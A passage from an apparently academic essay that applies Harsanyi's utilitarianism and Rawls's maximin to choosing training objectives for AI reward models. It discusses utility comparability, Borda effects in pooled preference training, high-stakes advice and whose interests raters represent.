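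The worst-group objective needs level comparability, because the developer has to know which group is worse off under each model. The table shows how changing only group B's scores affects each objective.

| Group B's scores | Model P: A, B | Model Q: A, B | Average: P, Q | Lowest: P, Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 10, 2 | 7, 6 | 8.4, 6.8 | 2, 6 |
| Plus 10 | 10, 12 | 7, 16 | 10.4, 8.8 | 10, 7 |
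| Times 10 | 10, 20 | 7, 60 | 12.0, 17.6 | 10, 7 |

If 10 is added to all of group B's scores, the average objective still selects P by the same margin of 1.6. But group A now has the lowest reward under both models, so the worst-group objective switches from Q to P. If group B's original scores are instead multiplied by 10, the average objective switches to Q and the worst-group objective switches to P.

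Harsanyi shows that, when the gaps between utilities have a meaningful size, a developer who cannot compare gains cannot simply fall back on the worst-group objective. Suppose the developer knows that 3 points in group A is as good as 5 in group B, and that 7 in group A is as good as 13 in group B. Then a gain of 4 points in group A is worth a gain of 8 in group B, so the developer can compare gains too. Full level comparability therefore requires everything that unit comparability does, and a common zero as well. A developer might still know that one group is worse off without having a complete scale, but would need evidence from outside the scores.

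### What choices leave open

Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, and their unit depends on how consistently people choose. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, write a rater's chance of picking y over z as

sigmoid((u(y) − u(z)) / τ),

where u is the rater's utility and τ is the amount of random noise in their choices. Suppose Ann's utilities for y and z differ by 1 and her noise is 1, while Bob's utilities differ by 10 and his noise is 10. Both pick y about 73% of the time. Bob cares ten times as much, but the developer could collect a million comparisons from each of them without finding out.

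Dong and colleagues set τ to 1 for everyone "for simplicity". Brodkey and colleagues explicitly make the same assumption, that all users are equally consistent. The assumption is convenient in a proof about something else, but it stipulates how to compare one person's gains with another's.

For groups, the unit also depends on how much the members agree. If group A's members pick y over z 90% of the time, the fitted gap is about 2.2. If group B's members are split 60 to 40, the gap is about 0.4, even if each of them feels as strongly as anyone in group A. A developer who fits separate reward models and averages them would then count group A's preference more than five times as heavily per person as group B's.

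Researchers have set the scale for raters' utilities in several ways. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* estimates each rater's utilities from that rater's own choices. Everyone's zero is the welfare they would get if the model chose at random between the two options, and the unit comes from how consistently they choose. The fitting method also penalises large estimates, and the penalty has more effect when there is less data. So if two raters had the same tastes but one had answered 20 questions and the other 200, the first would tend to get smaller scores and count for less in the average.

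Brodkey and colleagues divide the best score a group could have had by the score it gets. This ratio stays the same if the unit changes, but it still depends on where zero is set. Suppose P and Q are the only options. Group B's ratio under P is 6/2 = 3, and group A's under Q is 10/7, or about 1.43, so a developer who wants the largest ratio to be as small as possible chooses Q. If we add 10 to group B's scores, its ratio under P falls to 16/12, or about 1.33, and the developer chooses P. Brodkey and colleagues assume a meaningful zero by placing every user's utilities between 0 and 1. In their coffee experiment, they could measure welfare with people's ratings, but most preference datasets don't include such ratings.

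### Imagining someone else's life

Harsanyi compared utilities by imagining himself with another person's circumstances and tastes, which he called imaginative empathy. In the essay that Sen and Williams reprinted, he bases this method on a similarity postulate, the assumption that other people's basic psychological reactions are much like our own once we allow for differences in taste, education and the like.

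Harsanyi admits that the postulate is non-empirical, because no one can observe another person's feelings to test it directly. He defends it by pointing out that we already rely on it when we believe that other people are conscious. Everything we observe would be consistent with everyone else being an unfeeling robot, but we reject this because it would be arbitrary to posit a hidden difference between ourselves and people who behave as we do. Harsanyi thinks it would be just as arbitrary to accept that others enjoy a good dinner but deny that their enjoyment is roughly as great as ours.

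The postulate is a good reply to the claim that comparisons between people are meaningless. It is less useful for putting groups A and B on a common scale, because it applies only after we have allowed for all the differences between them, and the developer needs to measure those differences.

Harsanyi also thought that some comparisons were much harder than others. We can compare what people get from ordinary goods and from "the ordinary pleasures and calamities of human life". But if a group of people say they love a form of abstract art that leaves us cold, we may have no way to tell whether they enjoy it deeply or are deceiving themselves. He was not very worried about this, because few moral or political decisions depend on such cases. It may be a bigger problem for preference training, since raters often disagree about tone, humour and style, which are more like art than ordinary goods.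 The harm from dangerous medical advice is easier to compare.

Raters only compare outputs, so it is unclear who in a training pipeline would do the imagining. A developer's staff could do it, but Harsanyi warned that we make the most mistakes about people from a different culture and social background. The best candidates may be people who have belonged to both groups. Someone who speaks both a minority dialect and the standard language could compare how much it matters to be misunderstood in the dialect with how much it matters to get a stilted answer in the standard language. Several such people could make the comparison separately. Harsanyi took agreement between competent observers as a reason for confidence, but a panel drawn entirely from group A might agree because its members all knew little about group B.

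To automate the exercise, a developer would need something like Harsanyi's extended utility function, V, which takes a person's circumstances and psychological characteristics and gives the utility that such a person would get. A personalised reward model has similar inputs, since it takes an output and some information about the user. But if the developer trains it only on choices, the unit of its scores still depends on how consistently each user chooses. A score of 2 for Ann and a score of 2 for Bob would be comparable only if people who choose equally consistently also care equally about the outputs.

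### Is consistency a fair unit?

Economists have sometimes proposed that the smallest difference a person can notice should count equally for everyone. Harsanyi called this procedure "highly artificial" and said his own theory did not depend on it. Comparing Bradley-Terry scores across raters closely resembles this procedure. Psychologists often define a just noticeable difference as one that people detect 75% of the time, and under the Bradley-Terry model a rater picks the higher-scoring output 75% of the time when the scores differ by about 1.1. A developer who treats points as equal across raters therefore treats equally detectable differences as equally important. Harsanyi was not writing about reward models, but his objection seems to apply to them too.

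Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) defend the procedure in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*. They develop a suggestion that the economist Francis Edgeworth made in 1881, and argue that just noticeable differences provide a common unit that economists can find from consumers' choices alone. If they are right, a developer would have a principled reason to adopt the Bradley-Terry unit.

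But the unit gives more weight to people who can detect smaller differences. Suppose an editor can distinguish 20 levels of prose quality between the worst answer and the best, and an ordinary reader can distinguish only two. The editor's preference for the best answer over the worst would count ten times as much, although the reader may need a clear answer more. Raters are also inconsistent for reasons unrelated to perception, such as tiredness, boredom or low pay, and this inconsistency doesn't mean they care less about good answers.

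### Why ordinary training is not Harsanyi's average

Even if everyone's utilities were on one scale, pooling the comparisons would rank outputs by their Borda scores and not by their average utility. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proved this for preference training. Under the ideal conditions that Halpern and colleagues assume, the best-fitting scores for any two outputs y and z satisfy

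r(y) > r(z) if and only if Borda(y) > Borda(z).

At the best fit, no change to an output's score can improve the predictions, so the output's predicted chance of beating a random rival must equal its actual chance, which is its Borda score. Because the predicted chance rises with the output's score, the output with the higher Borda score must have the higher fitted score.

An example with three outputs shows how this can differ from average utility. Suppose everyone's utilities are on the same scale and everyone chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula.

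| | Group A (80%) | Group B (20%) | Average utility | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output x | 2 | 0 | 1.6 | 65% |
| Output y | 1 | 10 | 2.8 | 60% |
| Output z | 0 | 5 | 1.0 | 26% |

Harsanyi's chooser would pick y, but the reward model scores x highest. Each member of group A is 1 point better off with x than with y, while each member of group B is 10 points worse off. But group B's members make only 20% of the choices, however much they dislike x.

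The result also depends on which outputs the developer compares. Suppose the model had produced three near-identical versions of z. Because y beats z more often than x does, y's Borda score would rise to 69% and x's to 68%, so y would get the highest score even though no one's preferences had changed. Halpern and colleagues point out that such near-copies are common, because a language model can give the same answer in many wordings. They also note the common criticism that Borda scores favour bland outputs most people find acceptable over distinctive ones that some love and others hate.

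*The Sign Estimator* shows whose preferences count for less in pooled training, in a simplified setting where the differences between outputs follow a normal distribution. Training weights each rater's utilities by the average of p × (1 − p), where p is the rater's chance of picking a given output. Someone undecided on every comparison has a weight of 0.25, while someone who picks the same way 99% of the time has a weight of about 0.01. The people with the strongest preferences therefore get the least weight per point of utility. Separate reward models have the opposite bias, since they give larger scores to people who choose consistently, so switching from one method to the other would not produce Harsanyi's average.

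### How much welfare can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured the possible loss by dividing the best achievable average utility by the average that a training method achieves. They place everyone's utilities between 0 and 1 and assume that everyone chooses equally consistently, to a degree that we can call k. If each user supplies one comparison, then for any method there are populations in which this ratio is at least

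(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)).

At k = 1 this is 1.08, a loss of about 8%. At k = 5 it is about 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best average. A user at k = 5 picks the better of two outputs 73% of the time when their utilities differ by 0.2, and over 99% of the time when they differ by 1. The guarantee gets worse as people choose more reliably because perfectly reliable choices would show the direction of each preference but nothing about its strength.

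Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit. It trains a model so that no alternative would beat it on average in head-to-head comparisons. For large k, the worst case for ordinary training is at least about twice as bad, and when the developer also limits drift from the starting model, that worst case can grow exponentially with k. Real populations may be much easier to serve than these worst cases.

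Brodkey and colleagues extended the guarantee to every group at once. They also proved that the loss nearly disappears for a group whose members almost all share a favourite output, if the limit on drift allows the model to produce it. Comparisons are enough when people agree, because no one then has to weigh one person's gain against another's loss.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* explains the loss from pooled training in another way. Giving slightly more weight to one rater's answer to one question might raise or lower total welfare. When ordinary training reaches its optimum, these effects average to zero across all the answers, but some can still be positive and others negative. If the weights maximised welfare, every effect would be zero, because otherwise the developer could raise welfare by shifting weight to the answers with positive effects.

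The same paper used real choices to estimate how much welfare is lost under a rule that answers each question as a randomly chosen rater would. Pooled training approaches this rule as raters become perfectly consistent, if each rater has the same weight on every question. With 2,387 people's comparisons of language model answers, the rule lost 26% of the highest achievable welfare. It lost 16% on choices about who should get a kidney and 42% on trolley problems, in which people choose whom a driverless car should spare. These figures are more informative than worst cases, but they rely on utilities estimated from choices. If some raters are inconsistent because they are tired rather than because they care less, the true losses could be larger or smaller.

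### Could a developer collect better evidence?

A developer could ask raters how much better one output is than another, but one person's "much better" may be another's "slightly better", so the developer would still have to decide how to match their scales. People who care about the result also have a reason to exaggerate. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves that when pooled training responds to the strength of reported preferences, a person always gains by reporting stronger ones, however strong their report already is. If only the direction of each choice counts, they gain nothing by lying. A developer therefore faces a trade-off between learning how strong preferences are and getting honest reports. The incentive to exaggerate is weaker for paid raters, who may never use the model, than for users who give feedback on a product they rely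 on.

Users have less reason to exaggerate how much they prefer an answer if they must give something up to get it. A developer could ask what they would pay for the answer, or let them wait longer for it. Payment favours the rich, since someone who offers $1 a month may care more than someone with ten times the income who offers $5. Waiting is fairer in this respect, though a 30-second delay matters more to a nurse on a busy ward than to someone on holiday. Harsanyi preferred to use the risks people will take as evidence. This avoids both problems, but the developer must still match one person's scale with another's. All three methods could at least separate trivial preferences from serious ones for the same user, but they measure gains, so they cannot show which of two groups is worse off.

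Another remedy is to rescale each group's scores so that its worst option is 0 and its best is 1. Harsanyi called this artificial too, and the example of P and Q shows why. If they are the only options, group A scores P at 1 and Q at 0, and group B does the reverse. The average objective then gives P 0.8 and Q 0.2, which amounts to a majority vote, and the worst-group objective gives both models 0. If the developer adds a third model that group A would score at 0 on the original scale and group B at 2, group A's rescaled score for Q rises from 0 to 0.7. The worst-group objective then picks Q, even though nobody would want to release the model that changed the result. The method also treats a group that barely cares which model it gets the same as one that cares a great deal.

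A rough comparison may still be enough for the average objective, which favors P unless a point in group B is worth more than three times a point in group A. If people who have belonged to both groups thought a point in group B was worth between half and twice as much as one in group A, the developer could release P without settling on an exact figure. The worst-group objective favors Q unless group B's scores are more than 5 points too low relative to group A's. The developer can't determine whether they are from choices between outputs, from payments or from waiting times.

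## Are the stakes high enough for Rawls's maximin argument?

A developer who could prove that group B is worse off than group A under model P would still need a reason to choose by the worst case. Rawls argued that citizens have such a reason because, when a choice is grave enough, a rational person secures a good minimum instead of gambling on more. The argument depends on features of the original position that most choices lack, and a dispute about the length of an answer seems to lack all of them. Medical or legal advice may be different, as may a model that fails the same people thousands of times.

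### When to choose by the worst outcome

Rawls illustrates the maximin rule with three options whose results depend on circumstances outside the chooser's control. The figures are gains and losses in hundreds of dollars.

| | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | −7 | 8 | 12 |
| Option 2 | −8 | 7 | 14 |
| Option 3 | −5 | 6 | 8 |

The maximin rule picks option 3, which can lose at most $500, while the others could lose $700 or $800. But if the three circumstances are equally likely, option 3 gains $300 on average and each of the others gains about $433.

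Rawls thought it could make sense to pay such a price under three conditions, which he took from the economist William Fellner:

- The chooser has no sound basis for estimating how likely each outcome is.
- The chooser cares little about gaining more than the minimum that the rule secures.
- The other options could have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

Rawls argued that the original position meets, to a high degree, all three conditions for using maximin. The parties cannot list the societies they might find themselves in, let alone estimate the odds of each. His two principles guarantee them equal liberties and a satisfactory minimum, so they have little reason to try for more. A society that maximised utility might seriously restrict some people's liberty if others gained enough from it.

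According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls later gave the parties' ignorance of the probabilities only a minor role and rested the argument on the other two conditions, so parties who had some idea of the odds would still have reason to refuse the gamble. For example, someone who would risk the right to practise their religion for a chance of a higher income does not take their religion very seriously.

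The entry also stresses that the parties choose once and cannot reverse their choice. People can often recover from an ordinary bad bet by choosing better next time, but the parties are choosing the conditions under which they will make every later choice. Even someone who enjoys risk should be cautious here, because they may be born into a repressive society that never allows them to gamble.

### The flight to Chicago and the last dose of antibiotic

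Harsanyi rejected maximin behind the veil of ignorance because he thought it was a bad rule everywhere else. In his example, someone in New York can keep a dull, badly paid job there or take an excellent one in Chicago, but only if they fly out the next day. The plane might crash, so the worst outcome of going is death, while the worst outcome of staying is a dull job. Under maximin they should stay, however safe the flight and however much they want the Chicago job. By the same reasoning, they should never cross a street. Harsanyi considered it irrational to let a decision depend entirely on a very unlikely event. He accepted that maximin sometimes leads to sensible decisions, but only when maximising expected utility leads to nearly the same ones.

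Harsanyi also gave an example about distribution, in which a doctor has enough antibiotic to treat only one of two patients with pneumonia. With the drug, one patient, who is otherwise healthy, would recover fully, while the other, who has terminal cancer, would live a few months longer. Harsanyi took the difference principle to require treating the cancer patient, because that patient is worse off. He thought both utilitarianism and common sense favoured the patient who would benefit more.

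Harsanyi also denied that anyone can avoid using probabilities. In his example, a person chooses between two free bets, one that pays $100 if a certain candidate wins the next election and one that pays $100 if the candidate loses. Anyone who takes the first acts as if the candidate has at least an even chance of winning. People who follow maximin likewise act as if the worst outcome were almost certain, even if they never think about probabilities, and Harsanyi saw no justification for that estimate. He added that if the original position had really happened, the parties' descendants could have a legitimate grievance. One of them might be unable to get a life-saving drug, for example, because an ancestor had voted to give the worst-off absolute priority.

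### "A macro not a micro principle"

Rawls never recommended maximin for everyday choices such as whether to catch a plane. *A Theory of Justice* gives a counterexample in which one option pays either 0 or n, and another pays either 1/n or 1. Maximin always selects the second. When n is 1,000, this means giving up a chance at 1,000 to raise the worst outcome from 0 to 0.001. Rawls agrees that, as n grows, following maximin becomes irrational at some point.

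Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, separated two ideas that Harsanyi had treated together. He called maximin as a standard for fair distribution and maximin as a rule for uncertain choices "two very different things", and he set out to defend the standard without relying on the rule. He replied to the antibiotic example that the standard was "a macro not a micro principle" and was not meant for small-scale questions such as how a doctor should treat patients.

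Harsanyi called limiting maximin to large-scale choices a "singularly inept defense". He pointed out that a whole country also has to decide whether scarce medical staff should first treat the patients who would benefit most or the most hopelessly ill, and that this affects hundreds of thousands of people. He also asked at what number of people morality would change, if it depends on scale, and why it would change at that number.

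Harsanyi is right that the number of people cannot matter in itself. One family whose income an agency wrongly stops may have a problem of justice, even though a hundred million users who dislike a model's bullet points do not. But "macro" is better read as referring to the kind of thing a principle governs. Rules that people live under from birth and cannot easily leave differ from a doctor's decision in more than size, as explained in the earlier discussion of the basic structure.

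The larger version of the antibiotic example is also less damaging to Rawls than it looks. He identifies the least advantaged by their share of primary goods, and health is not on his list of those goods. The difference principle therefore doesn't require a health service to put the most hopelessly ill first. It gives little guidance on how to choose between patients, which may be a serious gap in the theory but is not the absurd result that Harsanyi described.

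The worst-group objective has no such defence. If a group is hard to serve whatever the developer does, perhaps because little good text exists in its language, the objective still puts even the smallest gain for that group ahead of everyone else's losses. Rawls argued that a just society will not face such lopsided choices, because equal liberty and fair opportunity limit inequality, and the remaining higher incomes mostly pay for things that benefit everyone. Nothing similar limits the trade-offs between group rewards, so his reply to his own counterexample doesn't help here either.

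Harsanyi and Rawls both think the traveller should take the flight to Chicago. They disagree about whether the original position differs enough from that choice to justify maximin. A defender of Rawls can also question the step from a traveller to a society, as *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness* does in its reply to Gustafsson. Whether a developer should use maximin therefore depends on whether choosing a model is more like taking the flight or founding a society, not on whether maximin is rational in general.

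### One bad answer

A single answer that is twice as long as the user wanted is much more like the flight, with less at stake. The developer can sample conversations to find out how often this happens, and can estimate how many users belong to each group. Either length is usually good enough, so the user may have little to gain above the minimum, but the worse answer is also tolerable. Maximin makes sense only when the outcome it secures is much better than the outcomes it avoids.

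A user who gets a poor answer can also ask again. If each attempt has an independent 80% chance of being acceptable, the chance of three failures in a row is 0.8%. The developer can revise the model too, whereas Rawls's parties must permanently accept the principles they choose.

Retrying helps only if the failures are independent and the user can tell that the answer was bad. A model that misreads someone's dialect on the first attempt will probably misread it on the third. Users can easily tell when the length or tone is wrong, but they often ask about medicine or law because they do not know the answer.

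### A thousand answers

The stakes may look different when we consider everything a model does for someone. Suppose each user asks 1,000 questions on which people disagree about the best answer, and each time 20% of users get the answer they like less. The average user loses 200 times, but the losses can be spread evenly across users or fall mostly on the same ones.

| | Losses for 20% of users | Losses for the other 80% | Average |
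|---|---|---|---|
| Chance decides who loses each time | About 200 | About 200 | 200 |
| The 20% lose more often | About 600 | About 100 | 200 |
| The same 20% always lose | 1,000 | 0 | 200 |

If each user has an independent 20% chance of losing each time, the standard deviation of a user's number of losses is √(1,000 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 13. Roughly 95% of users lose between 175 and 225 times, and the unluckiest of a million would lose only about 265 times. In the last row, one user in five loses every time. The average is the same in all three rows, so a developer can't tell from the average or the small size of each loss whether the model treats anyone badly.

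Rawls discussed the same contrast in reply to Edgeworth, who suggested that self-interested people would agree to maximise utility on every occasion because their gains and losses would even out in the long run. Rawls replied that this works only if each decision has small effects, the decisions are more or less independent, and either people move between winning and losing at random or some mechanism spreads the benefits. Major political decisions don't meet these conditions. If a country removes its tariffs on imported food, industrial workers may gain while landowners suffer losses that later decisions never make up. Rawls allowed that Edgeworth's argument might still support utility as a subordinate standard for "lesser questions of policy".

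Given that concession, someone can accept Rawls's whole theory and still let a developer maximise the average in AI training when losses are small and fall on different people each time, as in the top row. The case in the bottom row doesn't meet Edgeworth's requirement that losses fall on different people at different times.

A developer could supply the missing mechanism by settling a fifth of the disputed questions in group B's favor. But like the random answers in the earlier example, this would disappoint more people overall, so letting the model learn what each user prefers would usually be better.

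Persistent losses meet Rawls's conditions only if they add up to something serious. If each unwanted answer wastes ten seconds, a user who loses all 1,000 times wastes less than three hours, which may be unfair but is hardly intolerable. If each one takes five minutes to correct, the total is about 83 hours, or two working weeks, compared with 17 hours for someone who loses 200 times. Some losses also compound. A pupil whose tutor explains fractions badly will struggle with algebra, even if the later lessons are good.

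Anyone who does want to protect the worst-off group should look at this whole record rather than at each answer separately. For example, suppose a model answers two questions. On the first, it can give groups A and B either 9 and 1 points or 3 each, and on the second, either 1 and 9 or 3 each. Applying maximin to each question gives each group a total of 6 points, while choosing the unequal option both times gives each group 10. A developer using the worst-group objective avoids this mistake if they average each group's reward over many prompts before comparing the groups.

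### Advice that people cannot undo

A single answer can do lasting harm. A model might tell someone with heart attack symptoms to wait until morning, or give a tenant the wrong deadline for contesting an eviction. It might respond carelessly to someone who is thinking about suicide and does not ask again. By the time the developer corrects the model, the person may already have died or lost their home.

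These cases also make it easier to compare groups. Reward scores cannot show whether group B is worse off than group A, but a missed emergency is about as bad for a member of either group. In an invented example, two models, V and W, advise people on whether to seek urgent care. Of 10,000 people with a real emergency, 8,000 belong to group A and 2,000 to group B, whose members describe their symptoms in a dialect that V often misinterprets.

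| | Missed in group A | Missed in group B | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model V | 80 (1%) | 200 (10%) | 280 |
| Model W | 240 (3%) | 60 (3%) | 300 |

If every missed emergency counts equally, the average objective selects V, which misses 20 fewer than W. The worst-group objective, which protects the group at greatest risk, selects W. Rawls's maximin rule favours neither model, even though the stakes are very high, because the worst thing that can happen to a user is the same under both. The rule would favour W only if we treated a group's average risk as if it were an outcome for one person, as the worst-group objective does.

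Besides high stakes, Rawls's third condition requires an option that keeps everyone out of the intolerable outcome, as his two principles are supposed to do for citizens. Neither V nor W does this. Refusing all medical questions would not do it either, because some people who would have gone to hospital on the model's advice would stay at home. There may still be a good case for W, since a tenfold difference in risk is hard to justify to the people who bear the higher risk. But that argument is about fairness between groups, and someone could accept it while rejecting maximin.

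Maximin does better when a safeguard that burdens users little can come close to a guarantee. A model could always show the number of a crisis line when someone mentions suicide, or tell a tenant to confirm a deadline with the court. Most users would lose almost nothing, and a few might avoid disaster. Harsanyi's chooser would want these safeguards too. If an extra line of text takes 0.01 points from each of a million users, the total loss is 10,000 points, so the line is worth including if it prevents one loss of more than 10,000. Rawls noted that if people are risk-averse enough, maximising average utility could come close to the difference principle in practice.

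Harsanyi and maximin disagree again when the danger is remote. Suppose a feature gives every user 1 extra point but has a one-in-a-million chance of taking 10,000 points from them. The expected loss is 0.01 points, so Harsanyi's chooser accepts the feature, while maximin rejects it, just as it rejects the flight. Harsanyi seems right here, provided the developer knows the chance is one in a million.

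A developer may know exactly how many users belong to each group but often will not know how likely the model is to seriously harm them. If a model makes no dangerous mistakes in 3,000 independent tests, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, using the usual 95% confidence limit. Over a million similar conversations, that would mean up to 1,000 dangerous answers. Rare harms therefore come closer than group shares to meeting Rawls's condition that the odds are unknown.

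*The Harsanyi-Rawls debate* (2021) defends maximin on practical grounds for uncertain social decisions that people make on behalf of others. It argues that avoiding the worst outcome is simpler than calculating expected utility and easier to justify to everyone affected. Harsanyi had also allowed that maximin could be a useful approximation in work on taxation, because it needs less detailed comparison of people's utilities. The paper does not recommend maximin as a general rule, for individual decisions, or for problems with well-defined boundaries. A developer chooses for others, so the defence has some force for rare and poorly understood harms. It has little force for the choice between P and Q, where the options are clear and the developer can measure how often each disappoints people.

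### Which uses meet the conditions

A group has a special claim in a high-stakes domain only if its members face more of the harm than others do. The figures for V and W only illustrate such a gap, and a developer would have to test for a real one. It could describe the same emergencies in several dialects and at several levels of fluency, have doctors confirm that the symptoms had not changed, and count how often the model failed to recommend urgent care. With 200 descriptions from each group, a model like V would miss about 2 of group A's and 20 of group B's, a difference far too large to be chance. Comparing the groups' average ratings might not reveal the problem, because a user can give a high rating to a fluent answer that is dangerously wrong.

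The stakes in style, length and humour are too low to justify maximin, even when the same people always lose, although persistent losses may justify giving those people more weight. Tutoring is a harder case. One poor explanation does little harm, but a year of them can limit what a pupil is able to study next, and the pupil may not realise that anything is wrong. Medical, legal and crisis advice can meet Rawls's condition that the alternatives to maximin risk intolerable outcomes. In these areas, the argument supports safeguards for every user and limits on dangerous errors in any group, like the floors described earlier, more than it supports maximising the lowest group reward.

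The earlier example of a public agency that uses a model to assess benefit claims comes closest to fitting Rawls's argument. Claimants have an income at stake and no other agency to turn to, and slightly faster service is worth little to them compared with a secure minimum. The agency can also come close to guaranteeing that minimum by having an official review each case before it stops a payment and by continuing to pay during an appeal. Rawls's argument would favour a system with these protections over one without them. No formula for combining raters' preferences could provide the same protection, because a model trained with any such formula will still make mistakes.

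## Whose positions does the veil cover?

Anyone who uses the veil to choose a training objective has to decide whose places the imagined chooser might take: those of raters, current users, future users, people affected by outputs they never see, or everyone. For example, when a public agency uses a model to assess benefit claims, the claimants may never have prompted the model and probably never rated its outputs. Whether the chooser could be one of them can change the choice between models P and Q.

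### Raters and users

The argument for covering the raters' positions is that the developer has only their judgments. Halpern and colleagues define the preference that training tries to learn as the chance that a randomly drawn member of a target population prefers one output to another. Someone has to choose that population, and a developer who simply pools the raters' comparisons has in effect chosen the raters.

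A position is a place that someone might occupy under the rules. A rater who never uses the model is no better or worse off whichever model the developer releases, so the chooser has nothing to gain or lose by turning out to be that rater. One could instead treat raters as representatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Rawls increasingly described the parties as trustees, who do as well as they can for the people they represent. But a trustee has to consider what those people need, and a rater who only picks the better of two outputs need not think about anyone else.

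Users have a stronger claim than raters because they live with the model's answers. Suppose group B supplies 20% of the raters but 50% of the users. With the users' shares, P averages 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 and Q averages 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 6 = 6.5, so the average objective selects Q. With the raters' shares, it selects P, by 8.4 to 6.8. The worst-group objective selects Q either way.

### Who the raters are

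Developers have known for years that raters can differ from users. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, cites the team that built InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback. The team warned that its raters did not represent the full range of people who would use its models or be affected by them.

Recruitment rules account for some of the difference. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 31,250 human judgments of answers to open-ended questions. It accepted only people whose first language was English, with at least 100 completed tasks and an approval rate of 99% or higher. Such rules may improve data quality, but they exclude everyone who writes to a model in a second language. In *HPSv3* (2025), a study of preferences between images, 89% of the annotators were between 18 and 40. The paper presents this as an advantage, because people of that age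 know current fashions.

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) recruited paid crowdworkers to stand in for students preparing for an exam. Participants' education levels skewed differently for each language, and there were too few Chinese participants to balance the samples on a larger scale. The paper also warns that real students might behave differently, because many crowdworkers are experienced annotators with an incentive to pay attention.

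Rater pools are also skewed geographically. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) report that even in PRISM, a preference dataset with participants from 75 countries, over 65% of participants are white and more than 40% come from the United States and the United Kingdom. They also could not find enough people in Malaysia and Zimbabwe to evaluate their own models on Prolific, a popular recruitment platform.

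A developer can correct a known skew by giving raters different weights. If group B makes up 20% of raters and 50% of users, each rater in group B should count 2.5 times and each rater in group A 0.625 times. This makes the estimates less precise, since 1,000 raters weighted this way provide about as much information as 640 weighted equally. The developer also needs to know each group's share of raters and of the product's users, and the figures above cover only raters.

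Recruiting raters from among users may not fully avoid the problem. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government platform where members of the public put their own questions to models and compare the answers. To protect privacy and make it easy to take part, the platform does not ask about age, education or occupation, so nobody can reweight the results to match a wider population. Users also know that the platform may publish their prompts, and they are often reluctant to submit confidential ones. As a result, there are few questions from law and healthcare, where a bad answer can do serious harm.

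A skewed pool of raters does little damage if the groups want the same things. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) asked ten people to choose the preferable action in each of many scenarios. Raters favoured a given trait at consistent rates across all the demographic groups it recorded, though the paper recommends testing this with more people from more cultures. But Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found wide disagreement within every country. They showed everyday prompts, each with four possible answers, to 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

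Both findings could be true, because people can disagree widely even when age or sex does not predict which side they take. If so, reweighting by age or sex would change little, and a developer would do better to group raters by their answers.

Even perfectly representative raters can choose only among the outputs they see. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. When the researchers sampled four answers at a time from a model in the usual way, the set included an answer with traditional values only 15% of the time on average. When they asked the model for four answers that represented diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. Without such a step, a developer could recruit many religious raters and still not learn what they want.

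### People who do not use the model

People can gain or lose from an output they never see. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* concerns models whose decisions affect more than one person, and its data include choices about who should get a kidney and how to distribute charitable food. A patient waiting for a kidney may never use the model that ranks patients. Harsanyi's chooser has no reason to leave this patient out, because the model's decision affects the patient's utility.

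On Rawls's view, such people may have a stronger claim than users, because he sets aside most positions people enter voluntarily and concentrates on starting places, which nobody chooses. Unlike many users, the patient did not choose the model.

Suppose a recruiter uses a model to write rejection letters. One version writes curt letters and another writes considerate ones. The curt version is worth 5 points more to the recruiter, who saves time, and 0.1 points less to each of 200 applicants. It wins by 5 points if the developer counts only users, but loses by 15 if the developer counts everyone affected. To discover this, the developer would have to ask people to rate the letters as applicants, and it cannot find those people on its customer list.

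A developer who counts everyone also avoids a bias that comes from counting only current users, who tend to be the people a model already suits. Suppose 100 users get an average of 8.4 points, while 50 speakers of another language get nothing because the model doesn't work for them. If the developer improves the model so that those 50 people start using it and get 3 points each, nobody loses anything, but the average among users falls from 8.4 to 6.6. The average among all 150 people rises from 5.6 to 6.6.

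The opposite mistake occurred in the earlier example where half of group B stopped using P. The average among users rose from 8.4 to about 9.1, even though the total fell from 840 to 820 points and no one gained. In the essay that Sen and Williams reprinted, Harsanyi notes that average and total utility can favour different policies when those policies change how many people exist, and he strongly prefers the average in such cases. But someone who stops using a model still exists, so a developer who follows Harsanyi should keep counting them.

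"Everyone" could mean the members of one society or the whole world. Rawls's principles of justice apply within a society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* entry explains that when Rawls turned to international relations, he imagined a second original position whose members are peoples, each with its own government and culture, rather than individuals. For a model with users worldwide, Harsanyi's approach would give each person equal weight. Rawls's later approach might support a short list of terms that every people could accept and let each society decide the rest.

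Rawls also hides from the parties which generation they belong to, so that they will choose a saving rate that is fair to later generations. Ignorance alone did not produce this result, because Rawls assumed that the parties all live at the same time. Earlier generations have either saved for them or not, whatever they now decide, so they could agree to save nothing. He had to add further assumptions, including that the parties care about their descendants.

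Developers replace models much more often than one generation replaces another, so future users are mostly next year's users. A developer can try to forecast how many will belong to each group. The developer still faces something like the question of how much one generation should save for the next. Collecting comparisons in a language that few customers now speak uses money that the developer could spend on current users, and it mostly benefits future users. A developer who counts only current users would spend too little on it.

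### Where to draw the lines

The worst-group objective ignores group size, but it depends on how the developer defines the groups. Suppose group B has two equal halves. Under P, each half gets 2 points. Under Q, one half gets 1 point and the other gets 11, so group B still averages 6.

| | Average: P, Q | Lowest: P, Q |
|---|---|---|
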